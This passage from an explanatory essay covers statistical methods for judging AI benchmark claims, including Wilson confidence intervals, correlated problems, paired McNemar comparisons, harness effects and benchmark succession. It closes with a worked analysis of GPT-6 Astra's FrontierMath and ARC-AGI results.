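Answers need stricter checking when a developer has tried many problems. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in 1,000 bad solutions. A developer that tries 4,000 problems with a model that can't solve any of them would still get about four accepted solutions. Checking proofs in Lean largely avoids this problem, but using a language model as a referee doesn't.

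A failure is much weaker evidence about capability than a success. If we rule out only success rates that would make the observed failures less likely than 1 in 20, a model that fails a problem once could still solve it on up to 95% of attempts. The limit falls to 63% after three failures in a row and to 45% after five.

Results also depend on the budget. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 1, but not within the $300 limit. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the pricing error in that run made the model's budget display show only about $160 spent when the true figure was $300. The model might have worked differently with a correct display. Agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a usage limit. Before claiming that a model *can't* do a task, an evaluator should give it several attempts and a generous budget, and read the records to see why it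 failed.

### How often a model succeeds

To estimate a success rate, an evaluator needs the full set of attempted problems, which announcements often leave out, and a confidence interval that works for small numbers. The usual 95% interval for a score p on n problems is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, so it is unreliable for small numbers. For 2 successes out of 68, it runs from −1% to 7%. For 0 out of 68, it has zero width, which would imply certainty that the model would never solve a similar problem.

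Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

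where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2 out of 68, this gives 0.8% to 10.1%. For 0 out of 68, it gives an upper limit of 5.3%. A one-sided 95% limit for the same zero is slightly lower, at 4.3%.

These figures assume that the problems are independent. If success on one problem makes success on another more likely, the set provides less information than the same number of independent problems would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) corrects the standard error for how much results on related questions vary together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction roughly tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,030 independent questions.

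The 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős become 60 if the seven Sidon-set conjectures are counted as one problem and the three rival answers to the colouring problem as another. Many more of the problems could also be related. If the 68 fell into families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family, the variance of the overall score would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as if the results were independent. The set would then provide about as much information as 27 independent problems.

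| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Wilson, 60 groups | Wilson, worth 27 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 68 | −1% to 7% | 0.8% to 10.1% | 0.9% to 11.4% | 0.4% to 17% |
| 0 of 68 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 5.3% | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 12% |

Nobody knows the real correlation, so the last two columns only show how sensitive the result is to it. Miller's correction wouldn't help much here, because Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives unreliable intervals on small sets.

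Running the model again on the same problems reduces only part of the uncertainty. In an example from Miller, the model's success rates on individual problems are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Compared with one answer per problem, two answers reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of problems, and only adding more problems can reduce it. Treating four answers to each of 68 problems as 272 independent results would therefore make the confidence interval too narrow.

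All these intervals apply only to problems like the ones in the set. Bloom chose the 68 problems for their importance, so even the widest interval in the table doesn't apply to open problems in general.

### Whether one model is better than another

When two models attempt the same problems, only the problems that exactly one of them solves help to decide which is better. If the models are equally able, each of these problems is equally likely to have been solved by either model. The exact McNemar test uses this to calculate the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

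GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős conjectures, while four other models solved none. If GPT-6 Astra and one of those four were equally capable, each conjecture that only one of them solved would be equally likely to favour either model. Two such results would favour the same model half the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.5. Five solutions against none would give a p-value of 0.0625 and six would give 0.03, so GPT-6 Astra would have needed six to pass the usual 5% threshold.

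Comparing GPT-6 Astra with the other four models at once helps less than it seems to. If all five were equally able, the chance that GPT-6 Astra would solve both problems would be 1 in 25, but that figure applies only if someone had singled it out before the run. The chance that any one of the five would solve both is 1 in 5.

Even larger sets can fail to separate models that are close in capability. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed public results for systems submitted from 2023 to 2025 to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults. The top two systems each repaired 396 faults. Both succeeded on 378 and both failed on 86, so their results differed on 36. Comparing them fault by fault gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for the difference between their scores, rather than the 2.6 or so obtained by treating their results as independent.

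Even paired tests found no significant difference within any of the 29 adjacent pairs among the top thirty systems. Neighbours' total scores differed by a median of one problem, but they disagreed on a median of 61 problems. With 61 disagreements, a system would need to lead by 17 problems, or 3.4 percentage points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The top thirty scores spanned only 8.8 points.

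The leaderboard still shows differences between some systems. Of the 435 possible pairs among the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, though only 41 did after correction for multiple comparisons. On SWE-bench's larger test split, which has 2,294 problems and systems of very different ability, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs differed significantly. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two systems are equal. To show that, an evaluator would have to decide how small a difference is negligible and then rule out anything larger.

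Comparing more models raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equal and the tests were independent, at least one pair would look significantly different 54% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

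These tests treat each model's answers as fixed, but a second run can change them. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems in the original FrontierMath Tier 4 in each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight problems in total, four of them in only one run.

Harnesses cause larger differences in results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the SWE-bench leaderboard with nine harnesses, solving between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems. Liu and colleagues also found pairs of harnesses whose ranking reversed when the model changed, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't remove a harness's effect. A claim about the models alone requires testing both with the same harness.

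### From the kept problems to the target

A significant lead on a problem set may still not hold on the problems its builders left out. If they excluded a share W of the target, then

difference on target = (1 − W) × difference on kept problems + W × difference on excluded problems

This applies Li's weighted average to the whole target instead of the candidate pool. The model that leads on the kept problems falls behind overall if it trails on the excluded problems by more than (1 − W)/W times that lead.

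GPQA Diamond keeps 198 of the 448 questions in the main version of GPQA and leaves out the other 250, or 56%. A model that leads by 5 points on Diamond would lose its overall lead only if it trailed by more than 4.0 points (5 × 198/250) on those 250 questions. Such a swing seems unlikely within the same three sciences, especially as Diamond's questions were selected using people's answers, not models'. Anyone who has the 250 questions can check by running both models on them.

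A claim about graduate-level science in general is much harder to defend. If the kept questions were 10% of the target, a deficit of about 0.6 points on the rest would cancel the 5-point lead. If they were 1%, a deficit of about 0.05 points would cancel it. At 1%, the kept questions barely affect the overall score, so the claim depends on whether the unseen questions resemble them.

A small overall lead is a poor guide to which model is better at a particular subject. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares 15 open-weight models on questions from many existing benchmarks, sorted by subject. In 29.5% of the pairs of models, the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sport. Among pairs whose overall English scores were within 5 points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.2 points, but the typical gap within a subject was 4.7.

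### Whether progress is fast or slow

Benchmark builders usually make a new set when models have nearly solved the old one, and they often choose problems that current models fail. The best score then starts near zero again, however able the models have become. The table below illustrates this pattern using the logistic formula from item response theory. Builders release set A, with a difficulty of 3, when the best model's ability is 0, and set B, with a difficulty of 9, when that ability reaches 6.

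| Ability of the best model | Score on set A | Score on set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | not yet released |
| 3 | 50% | not yet released |
| 6 | 95% | 5% |
| 9 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 12 | almost 100% | 95% |

Launch scores were 5% on both sets, but set B's problems were harder, chosen to match better models, so comparing only the launch scores would miss the progress between them.

Scores on a single set can also make steady progress appear to speed up and then slow down. Suppose ability rises by one unit every four months. As ability goes from 0 to 2, the score on set A rises by 22 points in eight months, then by 46 points over the next eight months and by 22 again over the eight after that. The score rises fastest when the models' ability passes the difficulty of the set.

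Kapoor and colleagues list five well-known benchmarks that gained successors within two years, including SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. All three scores are from the same model, so the drop from 92.5% to 7.8% comes from the change of test.

When a new problem set replaces an old one, evaluators who want to measure a trend across both have to link them through models tested on each. The link will be weak if nearly all the older models score zero on the new set, as four of the five did on FrontierMath Erdős. Builders who want a usable trend should therefore include some problems that older models can solve.

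### Testing one announcement

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". The announcement's table gives 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The table also lists 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.

The result is very strong evidence that the model can solve problems of this kind, because the answers are hard to guess and one correct solution would have been enough to show it. By 12 September, AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位. This is also a claim about what AI can do, since it counts a problem as solved after a single success.

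The 98% rate is uncertain because the Wilson interval for 40 correct answers out of 41 is 87% to 99.6%. OpenAI also reports "the maximum at any effort", the best score across several settings for how long the model reasons. If a model had a 90% chance of solving each problem at each of five settings, its best score would average about 95%. A separate score on the problems held out from OpenAI would be better evidence but still imprecise, since even 20 out of 20 would only put the rate above about 84%.

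For the ranking, OpenAI didn't publish results for each problem, but GPT-6 Astra missed only one, so each comparison has just two possible cases, depending on whether the other model also missed that problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's row is approximate because its score of 83.0% doesn't exactly match a whole number of correct answers. The closest is 34, which would be 82.9%.

| Compared with | Problems solved | Disagreements if both missed that problem | Disagreements if the other model solved it |
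|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 to 0, p = 0.13 | 5 to 1, p = 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 34 | 6 to 0, p = 0.03 | 7 to 1, p = 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 10 to 0, p = 0.002 | 11 to 1, p = 0.006 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is well established on these problems, but its lead of almost ten points over Claude Fable 5.1 is not, in either case. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol depends on a single problem, and OpenAI could settle it by naming the problem that GPT-6 Astra missed.

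OpenAI also calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent" model, which ranks it over a much wider range of problems. In the same announcement, it scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. If both scores cover all 2,500 public questions, the gap is more than five standard errors, even without comparing the models question by question, although the tools may have differed. On a mix of problems like those in Tier 4 and those in Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra would score higher overall only if more than 44% were the Tier 4 kind. OpenAI doesn't say what mix of problems it has in mind.

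Readers may also use the announcement to judge how quickly models are improving. The Next Web (2026) highlighted the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but the gains between the same two models are very different on other sets.

| Problem set | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 0% | 3% | 3 |
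| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 |

GPQA Diamond was too easy to show much of a gain, and the Erdős set was too hard. The 92-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% also came from that harness, the gain under equal conditions is about 55 points.

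Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts GPT-6 Astra only 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The uncertainty in each model's rating is probably almost as large as that difference. At the average pace since GPT-5, 4 points is a little over three months of progress, a much more ordinary advance than the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest.
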